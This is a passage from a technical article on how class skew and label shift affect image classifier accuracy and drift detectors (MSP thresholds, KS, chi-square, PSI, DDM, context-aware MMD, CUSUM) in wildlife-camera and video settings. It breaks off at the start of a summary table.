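The species mix at real wildlife cameras is more skewed than at the locations in the Nazar experiment. At the cameras studied by Jeon and colleagues, the two most common species supplied 71% of the images on average, compared with 26% for the top two of 201 species at α = 1. The study included only busy cameras, with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. The mix also changed over time at the same camera, so a frozen classifier can lose accuracy between summer and winter for the same reason that its accuracy differs between two sites.

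Everyday video is also heavily skewed over short periods. Shen, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Video Classification via Adaptive Cascading of Deep Models*, examined 30 YouTube videos of activities such as cooking, home repair and cycling in cities. They applied a recogniser with 1,000 object classes to one in three frames and recorded its top answer. In 60% of ten-second segments, five objects accounted for 90% of the answers. In 90% of three-minute segments, 15 objects did. Because a model produced the labels, the true mixes may be somewhat more or less skewed.

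These measurements give a minimum for Σ π_k², and so for the variation in site accuracy. If n classes together have a share s, they add the least to Σ π_k², s²/n, when they are equally common. The table assumes that class accuracies vary by 15 points and that the common classes are chosen at random.

| Setting | Measured skew | Σ π_k² | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated app location, α = 1 | top 10 classes supply 50% | 0.047 | 3.1 |
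| Three minutes of video | top 15 classes supply 90% | at least 0.054 | at least 3.5 |
| Ten seconds of video | top 5 classes supply 90% | at least 0.162 | at least 6.0 |
| Wildlife camera | top 2 species supply 71% | at least 0.25 | at least 7.5 |

At a typical wildlife camera, which species is common affects overall accuracy at least twice as much as it did in the emulation. The minimum for the ten-second segments applies to the 60% of segments that reached this level of skew.

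For video, the true variation over a short period is probably larger than these figures. The accuracy a_k is an average over many different photos of a class, but ten seconds of video may show a single mug in a hundred nearly identical frames. If the classifier mislabels the mug once, it will probably do so in most of the frames. A raccoon that sits in front of a wildlife camera for several minutes has the same effect. Feng and colleagues note that the class mix in video may last for minutes or hours and then change suddenly, so accuracy can change suddenly too.

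There is less evidence for driving footage. If the traffic-style streams described earlier had contained only cars (98.4% accuracy) and trucks (53.8%), the overall accuracy of 88.8% would imply that 78% of the images showed cars. The same classifier would then be 76.1% accurate on a road with equal numbers of cars and trucks, and 62.7% at a depot where 80% of the vehicles were trucks.

Worldwide totals for species apps are strongly skewed, as with the honey bees on iNaturalist, but they don't show the mix in any one region. A region with thousands of users probably has a more even mix than a single camera, since the users visit many habitats. One user who mostly photographs birds at a garden feeder may have a more skewed mix than either.

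### Whether a Zipf distribution fits

The measured shares are too few to test whether real mixes follow a Zipf distribution, because some value of α will reproduce almost any single share. They can still be used to estimate how large α would have to be. For the top two of ten species at a camera to supply 71% of the images, α would have to be about 1.6. For 15 of 1,000 objects to supply 90% of the answers in a video segment, it would have to be about 1.7. For cows to make up more than half of the images in the 48-class NACTI collection, which combines many cameras rather than describing one site, it would have to be about 1.8. The "high skew" setting of α = 1 is mild compared with these values.

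Properly testing whether a site follows a Zipf distribution would require counts of all its species. If it does, a plot of each species' log share against its log rank is a straight line with slope −α. At a camera with only five or six species, many curves would fit the plot about equally well.

The fit matters little for predicting accuracy. Developers who have the counts for a site can predict its accuracy by putting the class shares directly into Σ π_k a_k. If they know how skewed the site is but not which species are common there, they can still use Σ π_k² to calculate how far its accuracy is likely to be from the balanced accuracy.

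## Why drift detectors fire more often when classes are skewed

Developers who cannot measure accuracy after release may monitor a drift detector instead. The class mix also affects the detector, even when every photo is as clear as the training photos.

### Flagging single photos

The simplest detector flags a photo when its MSP, the probability of the top class, is below 0.9. Write f_k for the share of class k's photos that it flags. Class k supplies a share π_k of a site's photos, so the detection rate is

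F = Σ π_k f_k = π_1 f_1 + π_2 f_2 + … + π_K f_K.

This is the formula for site accuracy with f_k in place of a_k. Under pure label shift the f_k are the same at every site, so only the class mix can change F. In the two-class example, the detector flags 20% of photos of the easy species and 60% of those of the hard species.

| Site | Easy species | Hard species | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
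| Mostly hard | 20% | 80% | 66% | 52% |
| Even | 50% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Mostly easy | 80% | 20% | 84% | 28% |

The detector flags almost twice as many photos at the mostly hard site as at the mostly easy one, and none of the photos is degraded.

Accuracy and detection rate move in opposite directions because a classifier is usually less confident on the classes it often gets wrong. If the flagged share f_k of each class falls linearly as its accuracy a_k rises, so that f_k = b − c·a_k, then the overall detection rate is F = b − c·A, where A is overall accuracy. In the example, b is 1.4 and c is 4/3, so each point of lost accuracy adds 1.33 points to the detection rate. The line fits exactly there because the example has only two classes, and it is at best an approximation with hundreds.

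Some classes don't follow this pattern. If a classifier splits its probability 51% to 49% between "monitor" and "screen", as in the earlier example, the detector flags every photo at a site with only monitors, even though every label is correct. Conversely, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would not flag the infrared photos of boar that classifiers mistook for deer, because the classifiers gave those labels probabilities of about 97% to 99%.

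The share of images flagged varies a good deal between classes in real classifiers. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set a single threshold so that a detector flagged 5% of ordinary images overall. The detector used the largest logit, which works in much the same way as the largest probability. For an ImageNet classifier, the flagged share ranged from 0% in some classes to 27% in the worst one, apparently with images grouped by predicted class. The standard deviation across classes was 4.8 percentage points. If each class had about 50 test images, chance alone would produce about 3 points, which leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 3.7. On CIFAR-10, where sampling error is much smaller, the range was 2.5% to 8.8%.

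In a simulation of 100,000 pairs of random class mixes for the CIFAR-10 classifier, one mix in each pair was used to set the threshold and the other to test it. The more the two mixes differed, the further the overall flag rate strayed from 5%, in either direction. The typical change was only about one percentage point, but most photos in a deployed system are ordinary, and one extra point means 10,000 more flags per million photos.

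### Nazar's detector

Hao and colleagues tested the 0.9 rule on their emulated animal app. They corrupted half of the photos with 16 types of degradation, such as fog and blur, and left the other half clean. They scored the detector by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of degraded photos that the detector flags, FP is the number of clean photos that it flags, and FN is the number of degraded photos that it misses. The best score was 0.73, and it changed little for thresholds near 0.9.

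An F1 score of 0.73 is modest, because a detector that flags every photo scores 0.67 on the same test. Out of 100 photos, it would flag all 50 degraded ones and all 50 clean ones, so F1 = 100/150. The score of 0.73 also doesn't determine how often the detector flags clean photos. A detector would get that score by flagging 60% of the degraded photos and 4% of the clean ones, or 80% and 39%.

Hao and colleagues take the higher detection rate and lower accuracy at α = 1 as evidence that low confidence is a good indicator of different kinds of drift. But the class shares were random, so, as with site accuracy, the expected detection rate is the plain average of the f_k, however skewed the mix is.

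Chance can still raise the detection rate. The variance formula for site accuracy also applies to the detection rate, and for 201 species at α = 1 the standard deviation of F at one location is 0.206 times that of the f_k. If the f_k have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the two-class example, the detection rate has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points at one location and 1.6 points in the average of seven. The average would then rise by 3 points or more in roughly 3% of experiments, and fall by at least as much equally often.

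The rise in detection rate and the fall in accuracy also largely have the same cause. A random draw that happens to make hard species common produces both, so seeing both is hardly stronger evidence of a general effect than seeing one.

In Nazar, a higher detection rate can also affect what the system identifies as a possible cause of drift. Each phone reports to a server whether it flagged a photo, along with details such as the weather and location. The server treats a detail as a possible cause if it passes four tests. The phones must have flagged at least 51% of the photos with that detail, and they must have flagged those photos at least 1.1 times as often as the rest. The other two tests require the detail to be reasonably common.

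Suppose two locations send the same number of photos, one with the 20/80 mix and the other with the 80/20 mix. Their detection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 1.86, so the server would list the first location as a cause of drift. By default, it would then adapt a version of the model for that location, even though every photo is clear. If the first location had a 25/75 mix instead, its detection rate would be 50% and the server would not list it.

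### Comparing batches of confidence scores

A detector can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare the maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) of a batch of recent photos with those of reference photos from before release. For every value z between 0 and 1, the test computes the share of photos in each set with an MSP of z or less. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any z.

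If G_k(z) is the share of class k's photos with an MSP of z or less, and π_k is class k's share of a site's photos, the site's curve is Σ π_k G_k(z). The curve's value at z = 0.9 is the detection rate, so the true gap between the site and reference curves is at least as large as the difference in their detection rates. That difference is 0.12 at the 20/80 site when the reference photos are balanced.

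The test raises an alarm at the 5% level, meaning in about 5% of batches when nothing has changed, if

D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m),

where n is the number of recent photos and m the number of reference photos. With a very large reference set, this is 1.36/√n. The threshold shrinks towards zero as photos accumulate, but a lasting difference in the class mix keeps the true gap where it is. The test will therefore eventually flag any difference in mix that changes the distribution of confidence scores at all. Solving for n gives n = (1.36/D)². The table also gives the time this takes at a location that sends 32 photos a day, as in the Nazar emulation.

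| True gap | Photos needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 130 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 740 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 4,600 | 144 |
| 0.01 | 18,500 | 578 |

With these numbers of photos, the test has about a 50% chance or higher of raising an alarm. A gap of 0.01 is too small to matter to the app's users, but a busy site could receive 18,500 photos in a day.

The KS test also responds equally to rises and falls in confidence. The 80/20 site is 0.12 away from the reference in the other direction, so the test raises an alarm there just as quickly, even though accuracy is 9 points higher than on the balanced test set. Random class mixes raise the per-photo rule's detection rate at some sites and lower it at others, and these changes average out. Both changes set off the KS test, so skew leads to more alarms on average from a batch test but not from the per-photo rule.

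The KS test is much less sensitive to the class mix in small batches. With 16 photos, the gap has to be about a third to trigger it. Hao and colleagues found that the KS test was slightly better than the 0.9 rule at detecting degraded photos in batches of more than four, and worse in smaller ones. They kept the 0.9 rule, which checks each photo separately, because batches raise practical questions, such as how long to wait for enough photos from one phone.

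In a broader comparison, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) changed test sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images in various ways and recorded how often different tests raised an alarm. Their best method overall ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten output probabilities and raised an alarm if any p-value was below 0.05/10. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests is called a Bonferroni correction.

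One change was a mild class skew, made by removing 10%, 50% or 100% of the images of one class. The method detected it in 7% of runs with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Removing a tenth of one class only reduces its share from 10% to 9.1%, so some of these tests were bound to miss the skew. When the test set contained only one class and some images were also rotated, shifted or enlarged, 20 images were enough for the method to detect the change in every run.

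### Counting predicted labels

A more direct way to detect a change in the class mix is to count how often the classifier predicts each class. If π_k is class k's share of the photos and C_kj is the share of class k's photos that the classifier labels as j, the predicted share of class j is Σ_k π_k C_kj. Lipton and colleagues showed that under label shift, a change in the true mix always changes the predicted mix if the confusion matrix C is invertible. C is not invertible if, for example, its rows for screens and monitors are identical. Replacing all the photos of screens with photos of monitors would then leave the predicted shares unchanged.

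The standard test for counts is Pearson's chi-square. For the app, with 201 species and a balanced reference set, n photos should give about n/201 predictions of each species. If O_k is the actual count for species k, the statistic is

X² = Σ (O_k − n/201)² / (n/201).

If nothing has changed, X² averages about 200 and exceeds 234 about 5% of the time. At α = 1, if the classifier labels every photo correctly, X² averages about 192 + 8.5n after n photos, so the average passes 234 at only n = 5.

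The threshold of 234 comes from an approximation meant for much larger counts, since five photos give an expected count of 0.025 per species. We can check the result directly by rewriting the formula as

X² = 402 × C/n + 201 − n,

where C is the number of pairs of photos with the same label. The test therefore amounts to counting repeats. With five photos and no repeats, X² is 196, and with one repeated species it is 276. The test raises an alarm as soon as any species appears twice, which happens 4.9% of the time if all species are equally common and about 35% of the time at α = 1.

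Twenty photos form 190 pairs. On average, 0.9 of these pairs match under the balanced mix and 9 match at α = 1. The chance of four or more matching pairs is about 3% under the balanced mix and roughly 80% at α = 1. A location with 32 photos a day would usually set off the test on its first day.

Classification errors make the test a little slower, because they spread some of the common species' photos over other labels. If the classifier is 76% accurate and its errors fall evenly on the other species, the excess of matching pairs shrinks by about 42%. Repeated photos of one animal make the test faster. The test assumes that photos are independent, but two pictures of the same moose also produce a matching pair.

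The table compares the detectors at a typical location with α = 1. It assumes that the f_k average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the detection rate is about 4 points from its average.

| What the detector compares | Photos for an even chance of an alarm | Days at 32 photos a day |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | about 580 | 18 |
| Distribution of confidence scores (KS) | up to 1,150 | up to 36 |
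| Counts of predicted labels (chi-square) | 10 to 15 | less than 1 |

Label counts respond fastest to strong skew, but they are not the most sensitive measure for every change. Across all the changes Rabanser and colleagues simulated, the chi-square test on predicted labels raised an alarm in 12% of runs with 50 images and 57% with 10,000, compared with 47% and 79% for KS tests on the output probabilities. Most of those changes altered the images, which may shift the probabilities before it changes many predicted labels.

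### Whether the alarm is false

When skew triggers an alarm, the site's photos do differ from the reference photos, but the alarm is a poor guide to accuracy. Three versions of the two-species app illustrate this. In each, the site has an 80/20 mix of the two species and the reference photos are balanced.

| Case | Change in predicted shares | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies of 90% and 60%, hard species common | 15 points | −9 points |
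| Both accuracies 75% | 15 points | 0 |
| Accuracies of 90% and 60%, easy species common | 15 points | +9 points |

In each of these cases, a test on predicted labels needs about 40 photos to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm. Neither the alarm nor how quickly it is raised shows whether the app has become worse for its users.

Researchers disagree about whether class skew counts as drift. Hao and colleagues treat it as a source of drift, so they consider an alarm under skew correct. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, define drift as a change that affects a model's performance. They state that a change from mostly dogs to mostly cats isn't drift and would normally not affect accuracy. But accuracy is unaffected only if the classifier is about equally accurate on dogs and cats. By their definition, a change in class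 mix that lowers accuracy from 75% to 66% would count as drift.

Their experiments do not test this case. They raised alarms by comparing the classifier's confidence before and after release, and simulated drift by adding images of a class the classifier had never seen while keeping the proportions of the known classes fixed. The results show that confidence reacts to unfamiliar classes, but not how it reacts to a new mix of familiar ones.

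Ackerman and colleagues also tried to detect drift from the predicted labels alone, using four standard methods for finding unusually large or small counts within a single set. On handwritten digits, all four raised alarms even without drift, because some digits are more common than others. The researchers concluded that the approach was useless and that changes in label distribution don't necessarily indicate drift. A chi-square test, which compares the counts with a reference, would avoid alarms caused by differences already present in the reference data, but not those caused by a new mix of classes.

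Changes that don't affect accuracy are common outside label shift too. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photos from the opposite side. Their tests detected the change, but accuracy did not drop. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes have slightly different shapes, and judged it harmless. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labeling by hand the new images that differ most from the old ones and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them.

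Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, argue that a change matters only if it makes the classifier perform worse. They attribute the many false alarms of earlier methods to comparing input data without regard to the classifier. Their detector, MD3, tracks the share of data in the region where the classifier is uncertain. With a mix of classes, that share is again a weighted average like Σ π_k f_k, so MD3 can also raise an alarm under skew. But if uncertainty and error are correlated, changes in this share roughly track changes in accuracy, while changes in label counts do not.

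Even with true labels, a drift detector can fire when only the class proportions have changed. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) monitors a classifier's error rate p and its standard error s on labelled data. It raises an alarm when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min, where p_min and s_min are the values from the time when p + s was lowest. For example, if the app has processed 1,000 balanced photos with an error rate of 25%, the standard error is 1.4 points and the alarm level is about 29.1%. If the user then moves to the 20/80 site, where the error rate is 34%, p + s crosses that level after about 500 more photos. The classifier is making more errors overall, but its accuracy on each species is the same as before.

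Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts*, point out that label shift affects every error-rate detector whenever errors differ between classes. They warn that the resulting spurious alarms can trigger needless adaptation. In their experiments, error-rate detectors raised excess alarms under label shift, while a detector that tracked each class separately did not.

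### Alarms under repeated testing

A detector that runs every day also raises false alarms by chance. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in w days is

1 − 0.95^w.

If there is no drift and daily tests are independent, testing at the 5% significance level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five days and a 79% chance over 30. Thirty days of tests at seven locations would produce about ten false alarms on average.

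Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, simulated overlapping tests. They drew 100 random numbers from a fixed distribution and, from the twentieth onward, tested all the numbers so far at the 5% level after each draw. About 23% of 10,000 repetitions produced at least one false alarm. False alarms were more common in the 2021 study by Ackerman and colleagues, which compared a first batch of 20 images with each later batch. In 58% of runs, the test raised an alarm before any drift had begun.

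Sequential tests account for repeated testing. Both studies use a change point model, which checks every moment at which the data might have changed. It raises its threshold as data accumulate to keep the chance of a false alarm at each step at a chosen level. False alarms still add up over a long period, but developers can choose the average time between them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a different family of sequential tests, called conformal test martingales, for monitoring AI systems after release.

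In the 2020 experiments, the sequential test raised no false alarms in any of 15 scenarios. The ordinary test did, and almost a third of its alarms were false on average with one of the two measures of change. But the sequential test was slower. It needed 18 batches of 16 images on average to detect a gradual change, while the ordinary test needed 13.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared five common detectors on tables of personal data, with 14 features per person. Each simulated day brought a random batch from the reference data, so every alarm in the 30 days was false. The worst detector was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in industry. It divides a feature's values into ten bins and computes

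PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i/q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of new and reference data in bin i. An alarm follows if the result is above 0.2. The average number of alarm days was 30 with batches of 50 people, 29 with 100, 12 with 150 and 1.6 with 200. With 300 or more, there were none.

Small batches can raise alarms even when nothing has changed, because the average PSI is then about (number of bins − 1)/n, or 9/50 = 0.18 for a batch of 50. This is already close to the alarm level, and each of the 14 features adds another chance of exceeding it. With one bin for each of 201 predicted species, the average would be about 200/n, so even 1,000 photos from an unchanged site would give a PSI of about 0.2.

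Singh's results for the other detectors are harder to interpret. The KS test raised alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30, although a single test at the 5% level should do so on about 1.5 days. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the tabulated counts are identical with and without it. The uncorrected figures may already include some correction, so they probably understate how often an uncorrected KS test raises false alarms.

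Corrections for repeated testing reduce only the alarms that come from chance. In the 2020 experiments by Ackerman and colleagues, the sequential test was meant to detect a change in the class mix, such as from animals to plants, and it did so in every scenario. It would also raise an alarm for a lasting class skew. At a location with 32 photos a day, a daily chi-square test on predicted species with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30 if all species were equally common. At α = 1, it would raise one on most days, even though the photos were as clear as before.

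## Detecting harmful change while allowing for a different class mix

To avoid alarms from skew alone, a drift detector has to compare images of the same class, for example this month's raccoon photos with raccoon photos from before release. A site where most photos show raccoons then triggers no alarm unless the raccoons themselves look different. But the detector usually has no labels, so it can't pick out the raccoon photos directly.

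Developers don't always want to ignore skew, though, because it can lower accuracy, as it does at the mostly hard site in the two-species example. Cobb and Van Looveren call a shift malicious if it worsens the model's performance, whatever its cause. An alarm can therefore mean either that the photos of some species look different or that accuracy has fallen, and developers need a different test for each.

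### Comparing photos with similar predictions

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let developers name a context that may vary freely, such as the time of day or the classifier's predictions. Their test checks only for changes that the context doesn't explain. If the context is time of day, a night-time batch containing only wolves and owls wouldn't count as drift, but owls in a daytime batch would.

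The test builds on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of photos differ:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference photos) + (average similarity within the recent photos) − 2 × (average similarity between reference and recent photos).

Similarity is 1 for identical photos and close to 0 for very different ones. As a crude example, let it be 1 for any two photos of the same species and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference photos are split evenly between one easy species and one hard species, while the recent photos are 20% easy and 80% hard. The average similarity is then 0.5 within the reference photos, 0.68 within the recent photos, and 0.5 between the two sets. The result is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, even though every photo is clear.

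The context-aware version sets aside a quarter of the recent photos. For each one, it recomputes the difference, giving weight only to photos with a similar context, then averages the results. If the context identifies the species, each comparison involves only one species and gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The next step is to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. An ordinary test shuffles the photos between the two sets many times, but this does not preserve the site's class mix. The context-aware test instead estimates how likely a photo with a given context is to be recent. With two sets of equal size, that probability is 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8) = 62% for the hard species and 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2) = 29% for the easy one. Reassigning the photos with these probabilities gives the recent set in each shuffle roughly the site's own mix. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of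 the shuffles produce a larger difference than the real one.

Whether the test ignores skew depends on the choice of context. Suppose developers choose only the app's displayed label as the context. When both species are equally common, 31% of the photos labelled as the easy species actually show the hard one. At the site with the 20/80 mix, 64% do. With enough photos, the test would detect this difference and raise an alarm, even though only the class mix differs.

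The full list of class probabilities avoids this problem if the probabilities are accurate. Let ρ_k be class k's share of the reference photos and p_k(x) the probability that photo x shows class k. Under label shift, photos like x are

λ(x) = Σ_k (π_k/ρ_k) p_k(x)

times as common at the site as in the reference set. Two photos with the same probabilities have the same λ, so they become more or less common together. A comparison among photos with the same probabilities therefore finds no difference.

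### False alarms and sensitivity of the context-aware test

The closest experiment to class skew used artificial points from two bell-shaped clouds, with different proportions in the reference and recent data. The context was a clustering model's estimate of the probability that a point came from the first cloud. When only the proportions change, the test's p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 100 runs, Cobb and Van Looveren found that the largest gap between the actual and ideal distributions was 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the sample size. A perfect test would usually give 0.05 to 0.15. A simpler method, which discards reference points until the two contexts match, had gaps of 0.28 to 0.38. However, 100 runs are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 8%.

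In a second experiment, they grouped ImageNet classes into six broad categories and trained a classifier to predict the category. The recent batches contained only images that the classifier assigned to certain categories. The gaps were 0.07 to 0.14 for the context-aware test and up to 0.89 for the simpler method. This is weaker evidence about class skew than it seems, because selecting images by predicted category doesn't change the comparison among images with equal predicted probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong.

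To measure sensitivity, the researchers replaced the 25 classes that made up one category with 25 others. They report the chance that a changed batch gets a lower p-value than an unchanged one, where 50% is no better than guessing. This chance was 55% with 128 images, 65% with 256 and 82% with 512. An ordinary MMD test reached only 58% with 512 images. A location that sends 32 photos a day would need 16 days to collect 512.

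The test averages over the recent photos, so rare classes have little influence on it. A fault that affects only a species with 1% of the photos changes about 1% of the average. Every species at the site also needs similar photos in the reference set. With 201 species, the context would be a list of 201 probabilities, while the largest experiment used a list of six.

Running the test after every new photo also requires new thresholds. Successive windows share almost all their photos, so their results are highly correlated. In their paper on sequential detectors, Cobb and Van Looveren show that reusing a threshold set for a single test can push the false alarm rate orders of magnitude below the intended level. The detector then takes longer to find real changes.

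### Tracking accuracy class by class

If true labels eventually arrive, developers can monitor each class's accuracy directly, since label shift moves the overall error rate but not the per-class accuracies. Prati and de Faria update the estimate for a class only when a label of that class arrives:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × (1 if the classifier was right, 0 if it was wrong).

For two classes, their detector computes

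(current accuracy − reference accuracy)² / (variance of the current estimate + variance of the reference estimate)

for each class and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a factor of 0.98, the current estimate is about as precise as an average over 99 photos. If the hard species' reference accuracy is 60% with a standard error of 3 points, it has to fall by about 20 points to reach a threshold of 12, which the researchers used in one setting with 1,000 predictions. With 3,000 predictions the threshold was 20.8, because more checks give more chances for a false alarm, and accuracy would have to fall by about 26 points.

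The researchers first tested the method on simulated two-class streams in which one class's share fell to a half or a fifth of its earlier value. They set the thresholds so that about 5% of unchanged streams raised an alarm. They then measured the excess false alarm rate, which is the percentage of streams with at least one alarm under label shift minus the percentage when nothing changed. Over 144 settings, this excess averaged −0.2 percentage points for the class-wise detector and 4.5 points for DDM, which monitors the overall error rate. DDM's excess reached 70 points when the classifier was 90% accurate on one class and 70% on the other.

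The results were similar for frozen classifiers on real records of electricity markets, flight delays, network attacks and forest cover, where the arithmetic of label shift is the same as for images. The excess was about −1 point for the class-wise detector. When the estimates instead faded with every arrival, regardless of class, the excess was 7 points on the first three datasets together and 11.5 on forest cover.

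The class-wise detector also failed when the researchers stopped drawing each class's records at random and kept them in their original order. With no change added, it raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on the electricity and flight data. In these data, neighbouring records resemble each other, and what each class looks like changes over time. Wildlife photos have the same two properties, because users photograph one moose several times and hares change colour. Correcting for the dependence between records cut the false alarm rate on the electricity data from 99% to between 22% and 25%, but it also cut the detection of a real change from over 90% to between 9% and 29%.

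Tracking accuracy and specificity for each species is a shortcut when there are many classes, but it brings back the skew problem because specificity depends on the class mix. A species' specificity is the share of photos of other species that the classifier does not label as that species. Suppose the classifier labels a quarter of foxes, but no moose, as raccoons. If foxes rise from half to three-quarters of the non-raccoon photos and the rest are moose, the share of those photos labelled "raccoon" rises from 12.5% to 18.8%, though the classifier treats each species as before. In simulations with three classes, where all errors on one class went to one other class, detectors that used specificity had an excess false alarm rate of 40 to 74 points. Detectors that tracked each row of the confusion matrix stayed within 3 points.

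No threshold can make up for having too few labelled examples of a rare class. The class-wise detector found a 20-point fall in accuracy in 85% of runs when about 250 labelled examples of the class followed the change, but in only 19% when there were 25. At a location where species frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with α = 1, the species in the middle of the ranking supplies 0.17% of the photos, so at 32 photos a day it takes about 15 months to collect 25 photos of it.

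Monitoring software also has to handle classes with no photos. On a typical day, such a location would have photos of about 22 of the 201 species. Some software scores an absent class as 0%, which would give a perfect classifier a balanced accuracy of 11% that day. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value for these classes.

Late labels distort measured accuracy less than selective ones. In a simulated stream where labels arrived after about 25 steps and the accuracy estimate had a memory of about 100 steps, the delay changed the measured accuracy on the positive class by less than a percentage point. When people checked all of the classifier's negative answers but only 10% of its positive ones, the measured accuracy was 43 points too low, because the records contained most of the misses and few of the successes. An app that gets the true species mainly from users' complaints would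 have the same bias.

### Testing for a change in the class mix

Developers may also want to know when the class mix itself has changed, so that they can adjust the classifier's predictions. Evans and G'Sell test for this with CUSUM, a method that accumulates evidence photo by photo. It starts with R = 1 and updates it for each new photo x:

new R = max(1, old R) × λ(x).

Suppose the mix of easy and hard species may change from 50/50 to 20/80. If p is the probability that a photo shows the hard species, then λ(x) = 0.4 + 1.2p. A photo with p = 0.9 multiplies R by 1.48, and one with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.52. The maximum keeps a long run of easy photos from delaying a later alarm. The threshold for R sets the average number of photos between false alarms.

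In simulations with two classes, the share of one class rose from 40% to 70%. All the methods had a false alarm about every 500 points. CUSUM needed 29 points on average to detect the change, the same as an ideal version that knew the true distributions. A general-purpose test on the classifier's scores needed 47 points with 200 training examples and 33 with 5,000.

CUSUM was much slower to detect the change when the classes themselves also changed. When the centres of the two classes moved closer together as the mix changed, the delay rose from 29 points to 70. When the centres moved past each other, the delay was 541 points, longer than the average time between false alarms without any change. In that case the two changes nearly cancelled out, so the average position of the points moved only from 0.6 to 0.65 in each direction.

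The method requires accurate probabilities, the old class mix, and either the new mix or a range of possible ones. One number describes the mix of two classes, and Evans and G'Sell average over its range, but describing the mix of 201 species takes 200 numbers. Developers could test each species against all the others, but the mix among the others may change too, as in the fox example.

CUSUM quickly detects a rare species becoming common but is slow to detect one disappearing. If a species made up 0.5% of the photos, each photo that clearly shows another animal multiplies R by only about 1.005, so it would take about 920 such photos to raise R a hundredfold.

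### Testing for a fall in accuracy

The most direct test for harm is to label some recent photos by hand and check whether accuracy has fallen below a limit. Suppose the developers accept a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, and fog lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on the easy species and from 60% to 45% on the hard one. Accuracy at the site with the 20/80 mix is then 52%. The table shows how many labelled photos a test at the 5% level needs to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm.

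| Photos at the 20/80 site | Accuracy | Labelled photos needed | Days, if experts label 1 photo in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 66% | 830 | 260 |
| Foggy | 52% | 43 | 13 |

The photos have to be a random sample. If experts check only the low-confidence ones, they will find too many errors.

This test can miss degradation at a site with many easy photos. At the site with the 80/20 mix, fog lowers accuracy from 84% to 73%, which is still within the limit. The test can also miss a total failure on a rare species. If a species makes up 1% of the photos and the classifier stops recognising it, site accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Some falls in accuracy are expected, such as those at night, so a single limit may not suit every hour of the day.

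With enough labelled photos of each class, developers can separate the effect of the mix from that of the fog. Prati and de Faria give the formula:

change in accuracy = Σ (average share of k) × (change in a_k) + Σ (change in share of k) × (average a_k),

where each average is taken over the values before and after the change. When accuracy falls from 75% on the balanced test to 52% at the foggy site, the first sum is −13.25 points, due to fog, and the second is −9.75 points, due to the mix.

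A related split was tested on simulated two-class streams, where it sorted alarms from a monitor of the F1 score by their cause. At one setting, it correctly attributed 93% of the alarms caused by a new class mix and 86% of those caused by a change in the classifier's performance. But the split can only be applied to alarms that have already occurred, and the monitor often missed real changes when the positive class was rare. After that class had fallen to 5% of the stream, the monitor responded to a later real change in only 3% to 19% of runs.

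### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels, the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, the mean MSP of the recent photos. If c_k is the average confidence on photos of class k, the estimate is Σ π_k c_k. It is right for every class mix only if c_k = a_k for each class.

Suppose the average confidence is 82% on the easy species and 68% on the hard one. On the balanced test set, the estimate is 75%, which matches the true accuracy. At the site with the 20/80 mix, the estimate is 71% but the true accuracy is 66%, so the estimated drop is less than half the true drop. A developer who checked only the balanced average would not notice the problem.

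When a classifier's own probabilities are used in place of labels that have not arrived, the performance estimate depends on how accurate those probabilities are. Prati and de Faria show this on two real datasets. For flight delays, the estimated accuracy was 9 points higher than the accuracy measured on flights with known outcomes, a gap about equal to the classifier's overconfidence. After they recalibrated the probabilities on the known outcomes, the gap was under 2 points. On a credit card dataset, most of the missing labels were for transactions that the classifier had flagged as fraud. Because the classifier gave these transactions high probabilities of fraud, the estimated F1 score was 0.95, while the true score was 0.01. Recalibration removed most of this error.

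The other option is to estimate each class's share of the site's photos, π_k, and calculate Σ π_k a_k, where a_k is the class's accuracy on the original test. Under pure label shift, this requires good estimates of π_k and a_k but not confidence scores that match accuracy. If fog lowers the classifier's accuracy at the site, the formula still uses the original a_k, so the estimate can miss the drop entirely. The estimate also has the sampling error of the original test, which is largest for species with few test photos.

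### How each method responds

The table assumes there are enough photos for a large change to be noticeable. "Degradation" means the classifier becomes less accurate on the species at the site.

| Method | Skew alone | Degradation alone | Skew and degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
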